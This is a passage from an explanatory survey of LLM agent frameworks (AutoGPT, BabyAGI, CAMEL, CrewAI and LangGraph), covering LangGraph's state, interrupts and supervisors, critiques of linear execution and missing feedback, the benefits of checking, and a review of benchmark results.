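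Saving the whole state each time also takes up storage. If every round adds a 1-kilobyte message to a list, the list reaches 1 megabyte after 1,000 rounds, but the saved copies total about 500 megabytes. A newer type of field, still in beta, saves only the changes.

### Pausing for a person

A node can pause the run by calling "interrupt". LangGraph then saves the state and stops, so the program does not have to keep running while it waits. Campos says LangGraph builds pauses on checkpoints because a person may take days or even months to reply, and many agents may be waiting at once.

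In the leap-year example, the fourth failure could lead to a node that shows a person the draft and the failed tests. Suppose the person replies that years divisible by 400 are leap years. The interrupt call returns this reply, the node stores it in the state, and an edge leads back to the writer. The developer would need to raise the attempt limit or reset the counter. Otherwise, the next failure would trigger another pause.

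LangGraph lets a person see and change more during a run than AutoGPT's approval prompt did. The developer can choose where to pause the run and which parts of the state to show, and the person can edit the state before the run continues.

### Supervisors, handovers and parallel workers

The same components can coordinate several agents. An agent can be a single node or a whole graph inside a larger one.

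A **supervisor** is a node whose model selects the next worker. For the article on quantum computing, the state would hold the research summary, the draft and the name of the next worker. The supervisor reads the state and writes the next worker's name to it, and a conditional edge leads to that worker. A fixed edge leads from each worker back to the supervisor, which then selects another worker or finishes.

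A LangGraph run with a supervisor, a researcher, a writer and an editor takes at least seven model calls, the same as with CrewAI's manager. But LangGraph's supervisor never has to copy out the 800-word draft, because the draft is already in the shared state. The supervisor can still choose the wrong worker, though the developer can prevent some of these mistakes in code, for example by sending the run to the researcher whenever the summary is empty.

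**A handover** passes control directly from one agent to another. The first agent's node returns a `Command` that both updates the state and specifies the next node. In a customer-support graph, the triage agent could store the label "technical" and a short description of the problem, then pass control to the technical specialist. The specialist keeps control unless it passes it to another agent. Tools can also return a `Command`, so a model can hand over a conversation by calling a tool.

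A Command does not cancel a node's fixed edges. If the triage node still had a fixed edge to the billing specialist, both specialists would run, which is the mistake CrewAI's manager made with the overheating laptop. LangChain advises against using both fixed edges and Commands for the same node.

**Parallel workers** are useful when the number of tasks isn't known in advance. If the goal is to find out what each competitor charges, a planning node might list five companies. A conditional edge then returns five "Send" instructions, each with the name of the worker node and an input for it. The five workers run in the same round, a reducer joins their results into one list, and the next node writes the report. LangChain's *Build checklist for the Graph API* uses the same pattern to write one joke per subject.

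Each worker receives only the input in its Send instruction, so the developer has to include the user's question as well as the company's name.

### What LangGraph leaves to the developer

LangGraph leaves the developer or a model to decide how to split a task. In the leap-year example, the developer chose to separate writing from testing. A planning node can have a model split the task, as with the five competitors, but LangGraph does not check whether the resulting plan is good. Before a run, it checks the graph's structure for faults such as disconnected nodes, but it can miss a loop with no exit.

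The developer also determines the quality of the check. If the test node had tried only 2023 and 2024, the first draft would have passed, and the run would have ended after two rounds with a function that is wrong about 1900. Replacing the test with a model that only reads the code would turn the external feedback into self-critique. The graph would have the same structure in both cases.

The developer also determines what information each agent gets. A node normally receives the whole state, and its code selects what goes into the prompt. If the writer's prompt leaves out the list of failed tests, the model won't receive it, even though it is in the state. LangGraph can also limit a node's input to certain fields and create private fields that only some nodes share. These restrictions are not a security barrier, because a node can still write to fields outside its declared input, and private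 fields appear by default in the output LangGraph streams during a run.

### Is a LangGraph workflow acyclic?

LangChain's documentation and some research papers emphasize the cycles in LangGraph workflows, although other papers describe the workflows as directed acyclic graphs (DAGs). *LangGraph.js*, LangChain's early guide to the JavaScript version, says that the main use of LangGraph is to add cycles and that it is "NOT optimized for only DAG workflows". For DAG-only workflows, LangChain recommended its older language for building chains. The current documentation still lists loops among the basic structures.

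People may assume that LangGraph's graphs are always acyclic because LangChain's earlier chains were. A developer can also build an acyclic graph in LangGraph, such as one that checks whether a number is even and then writes a message. The history of a finished run looks acyclic too, because each visit to a node, such as a writer, appears as a separate event.

A developer can rewrite any loop with a fixed limit as a graph without cycles by copying its nodes for each pass. The leap-year graph, with its four attempts, would need four writer nodes and four test nodes in a row, with an exit after each test, which is clumsy but possible. The developer can't do this for a supervisor with no fixed limit on its turns, because there is no way to know how many copies to make.

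### Current version and criticism

LangGraph 1.0 came out in October 2025. Version 1.2, from May 2026, added time limits for individual nodes and error handlers that can send the run to a different node after all retries fail, according to LangChain's *Changelog*. The latest release is version 1.2.24, from November 20, 2026, according to LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026). LangChain now builds its own ready-made agents on LangGraph, so many developers use it without designing a graph.

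The most direct criticism of the shared state comes from Thoughtworks (2025), a technology consultancy that rates software in its Technology Radar. It rated LangGraph "Trial" in April 2025 and noted its steep learning curve, then raised it to "Adopt" that November after its teams had strong results. In April 2026 it moved LangGraph back to "Trial", still considering it powerful but no longer the default choice for every agent system.

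Thoughtworks objected to starting with "a rigid graph and a massive shared state". It had seen good results from the approach used in frameworks such as Pydantic AI, where simple agents communicate by running code and developers add a graph later if they need one. Each agent has access only to the state it needs, which makes the system easier to test and debug.

This criticism fairly describes LangGraph's defaults. In a graph with twenty nodes and thirty fields, a developer who finds a wrong value may have to check many nodes to find which one wrote it. Private fields and limited inputs reduce the problem, but the developer has to set them up, and the saved snapshots only help trace an error after it happens. Thoughtworks based its judgement on experience and published no measurements, so it is hard to say how large the difference is.

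The objection is weaker for long jobs that must survive crashes or wait for a person, because the software needs a saved record of progress. Campos largely agrees with the critics about short jobs, and says an agent with a single prompt and no tools may not need LangGraph or any other framework.

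## Was their execution linear, and did they lack feedback?

By default, AutoGPT, BabyAGI, CAMEL and CrewAI all ran one task at a time, so critics who call them linear are largely right. LangGraph can run several steps at once and return to earlier ones. The claim that they lacked feedback is less accurate, since AutoGPT returned the result of every command to the model and BabyAGI revised its task list after every task. But they had no reliable way to tell whether a result was good, and no rule for what to do if it wasn't.

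The two problems need different remedies. Running tasks in parallel saves time, while checking results stops errors from spreading.

### Where the criticism came from

In the earliest version of this criticism, from June 2023, Talebirad and Nadiri wrote in *Multi-Agent Collaboration* that AutoGPT "might get stuck in a loop", which they blamed on its reliance on chaining thoughts together. The agent could not detect that it was stuck or had drifted off task.

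They proposed adding a supervisor agent that would review the main agent's recent activity and stop it if it was repeating itself. Agents could also criticize each other's work, or work in pairs, with one giving feedback and the other revising. For BabyAGI, they suggested feedback loops that would let its agents improve over time. BabyAGI already had feedback within a run, but it didn't carry lessons over to later work.

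Talebirad and Nadiri described this design but did not test it. A supervisor might have detected AutoGPT's three nearly identical marathon tables, but it would be another language model reading the same record and could make its own mistakes.

Later papers changed the complaint:

- In October 2023, Du, Luu and colleagues, in *From Static to Dynamic*, blamed AutoGPT's poor results in complex situations on a lack of long-term memory and task coordination. They added that BabyAGI could not identify and replace outdated knowledge in its memory.
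- *DANA* (2024) describes AutoGPT as slow and expensive because of its long task lists, and prone to getting stuck in loops.
- Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ComfyMind*, wrote that early systems like AutoGPT generate "static goal lists with minimal intermediate feedback".
- *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) identifies AutoGPT's central weakness as "the absence of failure recovery".
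- Carbowitz and Kumar (2026), in *SPOQ*, criticized AutoGPT and BabyAGI for lacking explicit dependency management and formal quality gates, meaning checks that work must pass before the next stage.

*ComfyMind* matches the code least well. The user's goals stayed fixed, but AutoGPT's model rewrote its plan in every reply and received the output of every command. The nested task lists that *DANA* describes don't match the spring 2023 code either. The two papers from 2026 come closer because they focus on recovery and checking. Most of these papers give AutoGPT only a few sentences of background before presenting their own system, which may explain why the descriptions are so imprecise.

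### Händler's ratings

*Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) was the most systematic early assessment. Händler examined the documentation, papers and code of seven systems, tried each one, and rated 12 aspects of its design. The seven systems did not include CrewAI or LangGraph.

Each aspect received an autonomy score from 0 to 2. A 0 means that fixed rules govern it, a 1 means that the model can adapt a predefined procedure, and a 2 means that the model organizes it for itself. These are some of the scores:

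| Aspect | AutoGPT | BabyAGI | CAMEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the goal into tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Orchestration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining the results | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Communication protocol | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt engineering | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Action management | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Using tools and data | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All seven systems scored 2 for splitting the goal. The zeros for orchestration and communication mean that fixed rules determined how agents received tasks and exchanged messages. So the model could invent tasks but had little control over how the system organized the work.

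Händler's definition of a score of 0 covers both strict chains and repeated cycles that follow preset rules, so BabyAGI scores 0 even though it runs in a loop. A higher score isn't necessarily better, since fixed rules can be more reliable for routine work.

Händler's text gives CAMEL a 2 for both prompt engineering and action management, but the table gives it a 1 for both. Action management covers how agents carry out tasks, delegate them and evaluate the results. Because the ratings conflict, it's unclear whether Händler considered CAMEL's agents as free as AutoGPT's to do these things.

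Händler assumed that AutoGPT had three separate agents, but the spring 2023 code did not have them. Händler also wrote that users could only approve or stop the next step, when they could also type corrections. The ratings therefore leave out AutoGPT's most direct source of external feedback.

Händler's observations of actual runs are more useful. Some runs never ended, because the system kept refining a solution or two agents kept talking. Others stopped because a task needed a tool or skill the system lacked. Händler concluded that the controls were too weak to catch these failures, which is a different problem from linear execution.

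### The criticism applied to all five

This table covers each project's original or default design.

| Framework | Who plans | Who chooses the next step | Parallel work | What is fed back | What stops the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | The model, again in every reply | The model | No | Command results, errors and user corrections | The model's finish command, the user or a cycle limit |
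| BabyAGI | The model, after every task | The software takes the first task on the model's list | No | The latest result goes to the planning prompt | An empty list or the user |
| CAMEL | The AI user, one instruction at a time | The AI user, with the software enforcing turns | No | The full conversation | The AI user's completion token or a software rule |
| CrewAI | The developer | The software, in the listed order | Only for tasks marked asynchronous | Tool results within a task; failed checks, in later versions | The end of the last task |
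| LangGraph | The developer, or a model in a planning step | The graph's edges, some of which consult a model | Yes | Anything a step writes to the shared state | No steps left to run, or a limit on rounds |

*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) describes linear execution precisely, using U(s) for the set of steps that are ready to run when the system is in state s. In an ordinary agent loop, U(s) never contains more than one step, because the model picks one action and waits for the result. A graph can have several steps ready at once. Wei found the ordinary loop in 42 of the 70 open-source agent projects surveyed, so AutoGPT's design was not unusual.

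The criticism fits CrewAI best, although most critics were writing about AutoGPT. According to CrewAI's early README, it supported only a sequential process at first, and no rule returned the crew to an earlier task. CrewAI added guardrail functions later, in version 0.95.0.

CAMEL's two models took turns in strict order, but each solution could change the next instruction, so the system did have feedback. That feedback came only from the models themselves, and neither detected that the trading bot would crash.

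LangChain built LangGraph partly in response to these problems. It called LangGraph's graphs "state machines". A developer decides where the loops are, and a model can make choices within them. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison of ten frameworks, is one of the papers that mistakenly describe these graphs as acyclic.

A graph doesn't guarantee good recovery, though. Wei reports that repeated failure loops were common in the graph-based systems surveyed and rare in those based on state machines. The observation is qualitative and hard to apply to LangGraph, which fits both descriptions.

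### What the loops of AutoGPT and BabyAGI lacked

AutoGPT and BabyAGI had no independent test of their results, as the incomplete marathon table and the invented weather forecasts showed.

They also had no record of which tasks depended on others. Suppose an agent has to collect competitors' prices and then compare them. If it fails to collect the prices, the software should delay the comparison, but neither program had the information to do this. The model had to keep track of the dependency or work it out again.

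AutoGPT and BabyAGI had no rule for handling failure. AutoGPT's model could try again after an error, but no code limited the number of similar attempts or forced a different approach. In BabyAGI, a failed task returned to the task list only if the model proposed it again.

Wei adds that a model can silently replace its plan during a run, which makes it hard to tell later which plan an action belonged to. For example, when a task dropped off BabyAGI's reordered list, there was no record of whether the model had removed it deliberately.

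*Model-Native Computing Architecture* compares these systems with a computer's operating system, which keeps programs separate, interrupts those that stall and prevents a failed program from damaging others. AutoGPT and BabyAGI had no such protections between tasks, so one invented forecast in BabyAGI could shape the tasks that followed. The paper exaggerates when it suggests that one failed task tends to send the whole run into endless loops or growing errors, since AutoGPT recovered from a poor search in the marathon run.

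*BMW Agents* (Crawford, Duffy and colleagues, 2024) describes a later design that repairs several of these faults. A planner lists the tasks and their dependencies. A queue releases each task only after the tasks it depends on are finished, and passes their results to it. A verifier then compares the final result with the user's request, and the system makes a new plan if the verifier rejects the result.

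To avoid bias, the verifier doesn't receive the plan or the intermediate results. In the basic version, it makes a single model call and returns only true or false. It could detect that a price comparison left out a competitor, but without tools it could not look up a price to check whether it was invented. A verdict of "false" also gives the planner little help in fixing the problem.

### What a missing check costs

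A simple calculation shows why checking matters in long runs. Suppose a job has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and every step has to succeed. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Now add a check after each step that catches 80% of errors and never rejects correct work. The system retries a rejected step once, with the same 95% chance of success, and accepts the second result. The chance that a step ends up correct is:

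0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

For 20 steps, this gives 0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.79. The check raises the chance of success from 36% to 79%, with an average of only 0.8 retries per run.

The benefit depends on the quality of the check and the retry:

| When the system checks | Errors caught | Correct work rejected | Retry succeeds | Whole job succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | None | No retry | 36% |
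| After every step | 80% | None | 95% | 79% |
| After every step | 80% | 10% | 95% | 71% |
| After every step | 80% | None | 50% | 54% |
| After every step | 20% | None | 95% | 44% |
| Once, at the end | 80% | None | 36%, for the whole job | 54% |

A retry success rate of 50% may be more realistic for a model that repeats its mistakes. Checking only at the end also adds about 10 steps per run on average, because a rejected job starts again from the first step.

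In real tasks, steps depend on each other. One wrong assumption can spoil many later steps, and some errors do no harm because the agent recovers from them. The table therefore compares ways of checking and does not predict how often AutoGPT would succeed.

Running the steps in parallel would not improve these odds. If all 20 simultaneous steps must succeed and each has a 95% chance of doing so, the overall chance of success is still 36%.

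### What running in sequence costs

Linear execution mainly costs time. Suppose a user wants a report on competitors' prices and customer reviews, and the job has six tasks:

| Task | Minutes | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A. Choose the competitors | 2 | None |
| B. Collect prices | 6 | A |
| C. Collect reviews | 2 | A |
| D. Put the prices in a table | 1 | B |
| E. Summarize the reviews | 5 | C |
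| F. Write the report | 4 | D and E |

One agent working through the list takes 20 minutes.

Carbowitz and Kumar's software groups tasks into "waves". The tasks in a wave can run at once, and the next wave starts when the slowest task has finished. Here the waves are A, then B and C, then D and E, then F. The total is 2 + 6 + 5 + 4 = 17 minutes. LangGraph's rounds would give the same result.

Some of the 17 minutes is unnecessary waiting. The reviews are ready after four minutes, but the summary can't start until the prices are ready at eight minutes. If each task starts as soon as the ones it depends on are finished, the job takes 13 minutes, the length of the critical path (the longest chain of dependent tasks). Both A–B–D–F and A–C–E–F take 13 minutes, so a third agent would not make the job faster.

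The time saved by running tasks in parallel depends on the tasks and the available computing power. Carbowitz and Kumar measured speedups of up to 14.3 times in simulated projects with no limit on parallel work. With real model calls on a system that could handle two at once, the speedup was 1.4 times. Wei cites another system, DynTaskMAS, that reduced execution time by 21–33%.

Wei also gives the example of a software repair that takes 11 turns in an agent loop but six rounds in a graph. Wei presents this as an ideal case, and it involves trying two alternative patches at once, which the proposed design otherwise excludes. The paper is a design proposal with no experiments.

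Parallel work also requires getting the dependencies between tasks right. If the planner forgets that summarizing reviews depends on collecting them, an agent might start the summary before anyone has collected the reviews. Similarly, when several copies of BabyAGI shared one task list, one copy could begin the report while another was still collecting prices. Wei cites WorfBench, a benchmark that showed a 15% gap between GPT-4's ability to plan a sequence and its ability to plan a graph.

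### Does self-critique count as feedback?

Self-critique counts as feedback if it can change what the agent does next. AutoGPT's criticism field could do this once it came before the command. But a model can criticize its work without being able to tell whether the work is correct.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer questions, review their answers for problems and then answer again, with no outside information. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two reviews.

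Some earlier studies found that self-correction helped, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Users rarely have this kind of external feedback, since they wouldn't need the model if they already knew the answer.

An unreliable review can do little to improve a strong model's answers. GPT-4 was 95.5% accurate before review, so correcting every mistake would add only 4.5 points, while changing one in twenty of its correct answers to a wrong one would subtract 4.8. Debate between several copies of a model did not solve the problem either, since in the same study it was less accurate than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

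These results apply directly to AutoGPT and CAMEL, which used the same generation of models. They say much less about current models.

Later systems have combined a model's judgement with evidence from running the work. Guo and colleagues' ComfyMind builds image and video workflows one step at a time. It runs each step, and a model that can interpret images describes the result. An evaluation agent then compares the finished output with the request. If the output fails, the planner receives a diagnosis and tries another approach, keeping the earlier steps that worked. The evaluation agent is still a model, but examining the actual image gives it new evidence.

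On the 200 tasks of ComfyBench, ComfyMind met the user's request in 83.0% of cases, compared with 32.5% for an earlier system, ComfyAgent. All of ComfyMind's workflows ran without errors, though 17% still produced the wrong image. Of ComfyAgent's workflows, 56.0% ran. Better checking explains only part of the difference, because ComfyMind also assembled its workflows from ready-made templates, while ComfyAgent generated them from scratch.

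Carbowitz and Kumar tested checks more directly by comparing software projects with and without them. In their system, one model writes the code and another scores it on ten measures of quality. Work that scores below 95% goes back with instructions for fixing it. The system also scores the plan before any coding starts. With both checks, defects fell from 0.34 to 0.20 per task, and the share of tests passed rose from 91.25% to 99.75%.

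If the reviewing model only reads the code, its review is close to self-critique, but the system also gets external feedback by trying to build the software after each wave. The result supports checking in general but doesn't show which kind helped most. It also shows the limits of testing, since the code still had one defect for every five tasks even though almost all the tests passed.

In another experiment, Carbowitz and Kumar added a person to review the plan. Defects fell from 0.47 to 0.03 per task, a 94% reduction, compared with 41% for the automated checks. The two experiments had different starting points, so the percentages are not directly comparable. But a person can know things about the project that are missing from the prompt, and a mistake in the plan is easiest to fix before any agent has acted on it.

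## How well did they perform, and was it the framework or the model?

AutoGPT failed most of its benchmark tasks in 2023, partly because of the models available and partly because of its prompts. On one set of household tasks, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised an AutoGPT-style agent's success rate from 7.5% to 48.5%. GPT-3.5 reached 54% on the same tasks in another framework, with better examples in its prompt. By 2026, AutoGPT, BabyAGI and LangGraph got almost identical scores when researchers gave them the same model and instructions. CAMEL ran one of the tests for 11 days without finishing it.

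### Shopping and housework in 2023

Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran four language models in the same AutoGPT-style agent, which kept AutoGPT's reply format. The researchers entered each task as the agent's goal and described every permitted action as a tool, with one to three examples. Descriptions without examples had worked poorly.

They used two simulated environments. WebShop is a mock online store with about 1.18 million products from Amazon. In one task, the agent had to buy a folding storage ottoman in faux leather that measured 60 × 40 × 40 cm and cost less than $160. The agent succeeded at a task only if the item it bought matched the whole request. ALFWorld, the text game on which Yao and colleagues had tested ReAct, has household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

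For comparison, Yang and colleagues used small models that other researchers had trained for each environment by having them imitate demonstrations.

| What made the choices | WebShop, 50 instructions | ALFWorld, 134 games |
|---|---|---|
| A rule that buys the first search result | 6.0% | Not applicable |
| Small trained model | 22.7% | 30.6% |
| Agent with Vicuna, an open model | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent with GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 7.5% |
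| Agent with Claude | 14.0% | 8.2% |
| Agent with GPT-4 | 24.0% | 48.5% |

In the shop, GPT-4 led the trained model by less than one purchase in 50. Its lead in ALFWorld was much clearer, at 65 games to 41, even though it was limited to 35 steps per game and the trained model was allowed 50. Vicuna scored nothing because it could not write replies in the format the software required.

The results also show the weakness of AutoGPT's stopping rule, which relied on the model to judge when the job was done. The GPT-3.5 agent finished 87% of its household games within the step limit but succeeded in only 7.5%. GPT-4 judged completion far more accurately, finishing 58% of the games and succeeding in 48.5%.

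On the shopping task, AutoGPT with GPT-4 bought something in 68% of its runs, but only 35% of those purchases were right, so a customer would have had to return about two in three. Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use, which is generous for this task, though they had a fair point that buying nothing can be better than buying the wrong item.

### AutoGPT on GAIA, browser tasks and math

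*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark on which CAMEL's Workforce later scored 69.70%. It has 466 questions, most of which require finding and combining information from several sources. One of the easiest is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex.

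GPT-4 with plugins (add-on tools for ChatGPT) answered 15% of the questions correctly. It got no more than 30% of the easiest questions right and none of the hardest. Mialon and colleagues had to pick the plugins by hand for each question, so a person did some of the orchestration.

AutoGPT also used GPT-4, and chose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues found it slow and called its results disappointing on the middle level, and even on the easiest level compared with GPT-4 without plugins. One of them worked at AutoGPT, so they had no obvious reason to be unfair to it. They suspected that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call GPT-4 were responsible, and recommended testing it again.

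Access to tools was therefore not enough. GPT-4 with plugins sometimes reworded a failed search or returned to an earlier step, so it already showed some of the behavior AutoGPT's loop was meant to produce.

GAIA is now close to solved. CustomGPT.ai's score of 93.36% in June 2026 is slightly higher than the human score from 2023.

AutoGen's developers, who were building a competing framework, could not obtain a score for AutoGPT on MiniWoB++, a set of small browser tasks such as opening a section of a web page and clicking a button. AutoGPT accepted goals in plain English, but they found no clear way to make it follow the benchmark's rules for controlling the browser. Their own two-agent system succeeded 52.8% of the time across 49 tasks.

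AutoGen's developers also gave AutoGPT two hard math problems, three times each, with GPT-4 as the model. It failed all six attempts. The model wrote Python code that never printed its result, so the software had no answer to return to the model. AutoGen solved the same problems in five of six attempts. The developers had an interest in the outcome and tested only two problems, but the fault in AutoGPT's feedback loop is easy to recognize.

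### Twenty-two frameworks with one model

In April 2026, Rasheed and colleagues published a much broader comparison, covering 22 frameworks, including all five described here. Every framework used GPT-5.2, with the same prompts, worked examples, limits on reply length, computer and web search tool. Each framework ran two agents, one to answer the question and the other to check the answer.

The tasks came from three benchmarks with 16,495 questions in total. BBH (Big-Bench Hard) has 27 kinds of reasoning puzzles, GSM8K has grade-school math problems, and ARC has multiple-choice science questions from school tests. The times and costs below are totals for all three.

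| Framework | BBH | GSM8K | ARC | Mean | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAGI | 89.8% | 44.5% | 91.8% | 75.3% | 18 hours | $30.90 |
| AutoGPT | 90.8% | 44.4% | 90.8% | 75.3% | 19 hours | $31.07 |
| LangGraph | 89.8% | 44.4% | 89.6% | 74.6% | 20 hours | $29.41 |
| CrewAI | 78.9% | 42.8% | 91.5% | 71.1% | 28 hours | $24.06 |
| CAMEL | Not finished | Not finished | 8.8% | None | Over 349 hours | Not known |

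Thirteen of the 22 frameworks, including BabyAGI, AutoGPT and LangGraph, had mean scores between 74.6% and 75.9%. LangGraph scored lowest in this group, but was less than one percentage point behind BabyAGI.

Rasheed and colleagues gave every framework the same two agents and the same instructions, which removed most of the differences between the designs. The comparison mainly tested the rest of the software, such as how it stores messages, retries failed calls and reads answers, so it does not show that a task list, a single loop and a graph work equally well.

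Rasheed and colleagues did not test BabyAGI's 2023 task loop. They used the main BabyAGI repository, which now contains a newer program instead. AutoGPT's repository contains both the original agent and the newer platform.

The questions also made little use of the frameworks, because school science questions do not need a task list or a team of specialists. Rasheed and colleagues report no score for GPT-5.2 on its own, so the model might have reached the frameworks' shared score of about 75% without any of them.

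CrewAI fell behind almost entirely on BBH, where it scored 11 points lower than LangGraph. Rasheed and colleagues do not explain why. Over the three benchmarks, CrewAI took 40% longer than LangGraph but cost 18% less. Part of that saving may not be real, because the logs did not record tokens for tasks that ended in an error, and Rasheed and colleagues had to estimate them from OpenAI's usage records.

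### How a framework can waste a good model

The worst results came from faults in the software around the model. CAMEL ran on BBH for almost 267 hours before Rasheed and colleagues stopped it, and on GSM8K for another 73 hours. It accumulated an enormous conversation record, then repeatedly cut it down to fit the context window, which took many calls and produced very little output.

Li and colleagues foresaw the problem in 2023, when they capped the length of CAMEL's conversations. CAMEL scored 8.75% on ARC, the one benchmark it finished. Most ARC questions have four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. A score that far below chance suggests that many answers were missing or unusable, so it is also not a sign of poor reasoning.

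Other frameworks failed in related ways:

- **Upsonic** called the model again whenever it could not extract an answer in the expected format, and its prompts grew with each attempt. It spent $1,434 in one day, or 45% of the budget for the whole study. The published count of 4.78 million tokens is probably far too low, since at the price the other frameworks paid, that many would have cost less than $9.
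- **AutoGen** scored 90.9% on ARC but 24.1% on BBH and 4.6% on GSM8K. Its agents exchanged so many messages that they used up the quota of calls and ended the run early. The low scores therefore include questions that it never properly attempted.
- **Mastra** ran out of calls in the same way and did not complete BBH.

These frameworks all used GPT-5.2, as did the thirteen that did well, so on short questions a framework could improve the model's results only a little but could make them much worse. Rasheed and colleagues recommend choosing a framework first for its memory management, failure handling and cost control, and only then for its type of architecture.

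They also report a statistically significant spread among the frameworks with role-based agents, but their test compared the average scores on the three benchmarks, so it mostly detected that the math scores were low. The test therefore does not show that the frameworks differed, although their individual scores do.

### A suspicious math score

The leading frameworks all scored about 44% on GSM8K. Rasheed and colleagues attribute this to the model's weakness in multi-step arithmetic, which the frameworks failed to overcome.

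It is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 failed more than half of a set of problems about prices and travel times. The much older GPT-4 answered 95.5% of grade-school math problems correctly in Huang and colleagues' 2023 experiments on self-critique, and Rasheed and colleagues themselves cite a score of 40.3% for GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics.

The scores are also too similar, with all thirteen leading frameworks between 44.2% and 44.6%. The most likely explanation is a fault that every run shared, such as an error in how the evaluation software extracted the final number or compared it with the right answer. A limit on reply length could also have cut off some answers.

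Such a fault would affect all the frameworks, so it would not change their order much, but it would make their mean scores misleading. If GPT-5.2's true score is near 95%, AutoGPT's mean would be about 92%, not 75%.

### What developers have trouble with

*An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* used public GitHub discussions to examine how hard frameworks are to use, which benchmarks don't measure. The researchers began with 1,575 agent projects and 8,710 discussions about them. They used a version of GPT-4 to summarize each discussion and checked 500 of the summaries by hand. They then collected 11,910 discussions about ten frameworks, which did not include AutoGPT.

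They sorted the problems in the first set into four groups:

- Faults in the agent's internal logic made up just over a third. The largest part, at 21.6% of all problems, concerned tasks that did not end properly. Another 9.9% came from poor handling of messages, such as agents sending duplicate replies after a task was finished.
- Connecting tools and outside services accounted for 25.6%.
- Conflicts between software versions accounted for 23.5%.
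- Performance problems, including lost memory and slow responses, accounted for 16.0%.

The paper's introduction gives different figures for tools (14%) and performance (25%). The figures listed here come from its results section and are more consistent, since the four groups add up to 100%.

AutoGPT and BabyAGI had trouble ending tasks, and two years later this was still the largest category of complaint. In about 8% of cases, agents or tools kept calling one another until the software reached a limit.

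The second set of discussions gives a rough picture of each framework.

| Framework | Discussions | Typical complaints |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 978 | Scattered documentation; close dependence on LangChain; little support for workflows that change during a run |
| BabyAGI | 403 | Outdated documentation; developers must write their own stopping rules and save the state themselves |
| CAMEL | 249 | Abstract examples; few practical tools; poor handling of long conversations |
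| CrewAI | 224 | Strict version requirements that clash with other software; no checks on the inputs to a task |

The complaint about CAMEL's long conversations matches its failure in the 2026 comparison. The findings on CrewAI are less consistent, as the researchers call its documentation insufficient in one sentence and excellent in a summary of the same results.

These discussion counts can't be turned into failure rates. LangGraph has more than four times as many discussions as CrewAI, but it also has more users. According to the researchers' GitHub data, about 33,400 other projects depended on LangGraph and 17,200 on CrewAI. That is 29 discussions per thousand dependent projects for LangGraph and 13 for CrewAI.

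Even this comparison is unfair, because a GitHub count misses CrewAI's separate forum, where users discuss problems such as managers that fail to delegate. The ratio also means little. For example, CAMEL had 249 discussions and only 163 dependent projects, probably because it is used in research.

The number of complaints about a framework can depend on how many people still use it and how ambitious their projects are, as well as on how good it is. It is also hard to tell which framework is to blame for a problem. Among the most popular quarter of the projects, 96% used two or more frameworks, and a version conflict between two of them is not clearly the fault of either.

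GitHub stars can be a poor guide to how widely a framework is used. BabyAGI had 21,900 stars but appeared in only three of the 1,575 projects, while LangGraph had slightly fewer stars and appeared in 26.

### Changing one part at a time

The way to separate the framework's effect from the model's is to change one and keep the other fixed. Let S(m, f) be the success rate of model m in framework f. Then:

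Effect of a better model = S(m₂, f) − S(m₁, f)

Effect of a different framework = S(m, f₂) − S(m, f₁)

Yang and colleagues also tested an altered version of their agent, which makes both calculations possible. In this version, the software added suggestions from the small trained model to the prompt before each choice and told the language model to use its own judgement. It gave five suggestions at a time in WebShop and one in ALFWorld.

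| Environment and model | Without suggestions | With suggestions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, GPT-3.5 | 12.0% | 23.0% | +11.0 |
| WebShop, GPT-4 | 24.0% | 32.0% | +8.0 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | 7.5% | 3.0% | −4.5 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-4 | 48.5% | 51.5% | +3.0 |

In the shop, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 added 12 points, and giving GPT-3.5 the suggestions helped almost as much. In the household game, switching to GPT-4 added 41 points, while the suggestions made GPT-3.5 worse.

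The difference came from the quality of the advice. The trained household model often got stuck, for instance going to the same cabinet dozens of times, and GPT-3.5 tended to copy the repetition. GPT-4 rejected 85% of the suggestions and could sometimes pick out the useful first step of a repetitive pattern. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random suggestions in the shop, its success rate fell from 12% to 6%.

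So the two effects do not simply add up. In ALFWorld, the suggestions were worth 7.5 points more to GPT-4 than to GPT-3.5:

3.0 − (−4.5) = 7.5

GPT-4 gained only four games and GPT-3.5 lost only six, but these results illustrate a general difficulty with feedback from another agent. The model receiving the feedback must be good enough to tell when the feedback is wrong.

Comparing Yang and colleagues' result with AutoGen's shows the largest effect of a framework. Both teams ran GPT-3.5 on 134 unseen ALFWorld games, and it succeeded in 54% of them with AutoGen, against 7.5% in the AutoGPT-style agent. AutoGen's prompt contained two complete solved games, whereas Yang and colleagues showed only how to use each action. AutoGen's software also replaced each proposed action with the most similar valid one, so small errors in wording did less harm. The two teams may have used different versions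 of GPT-3.5, but that is unlikely to explain the 46-point gap.

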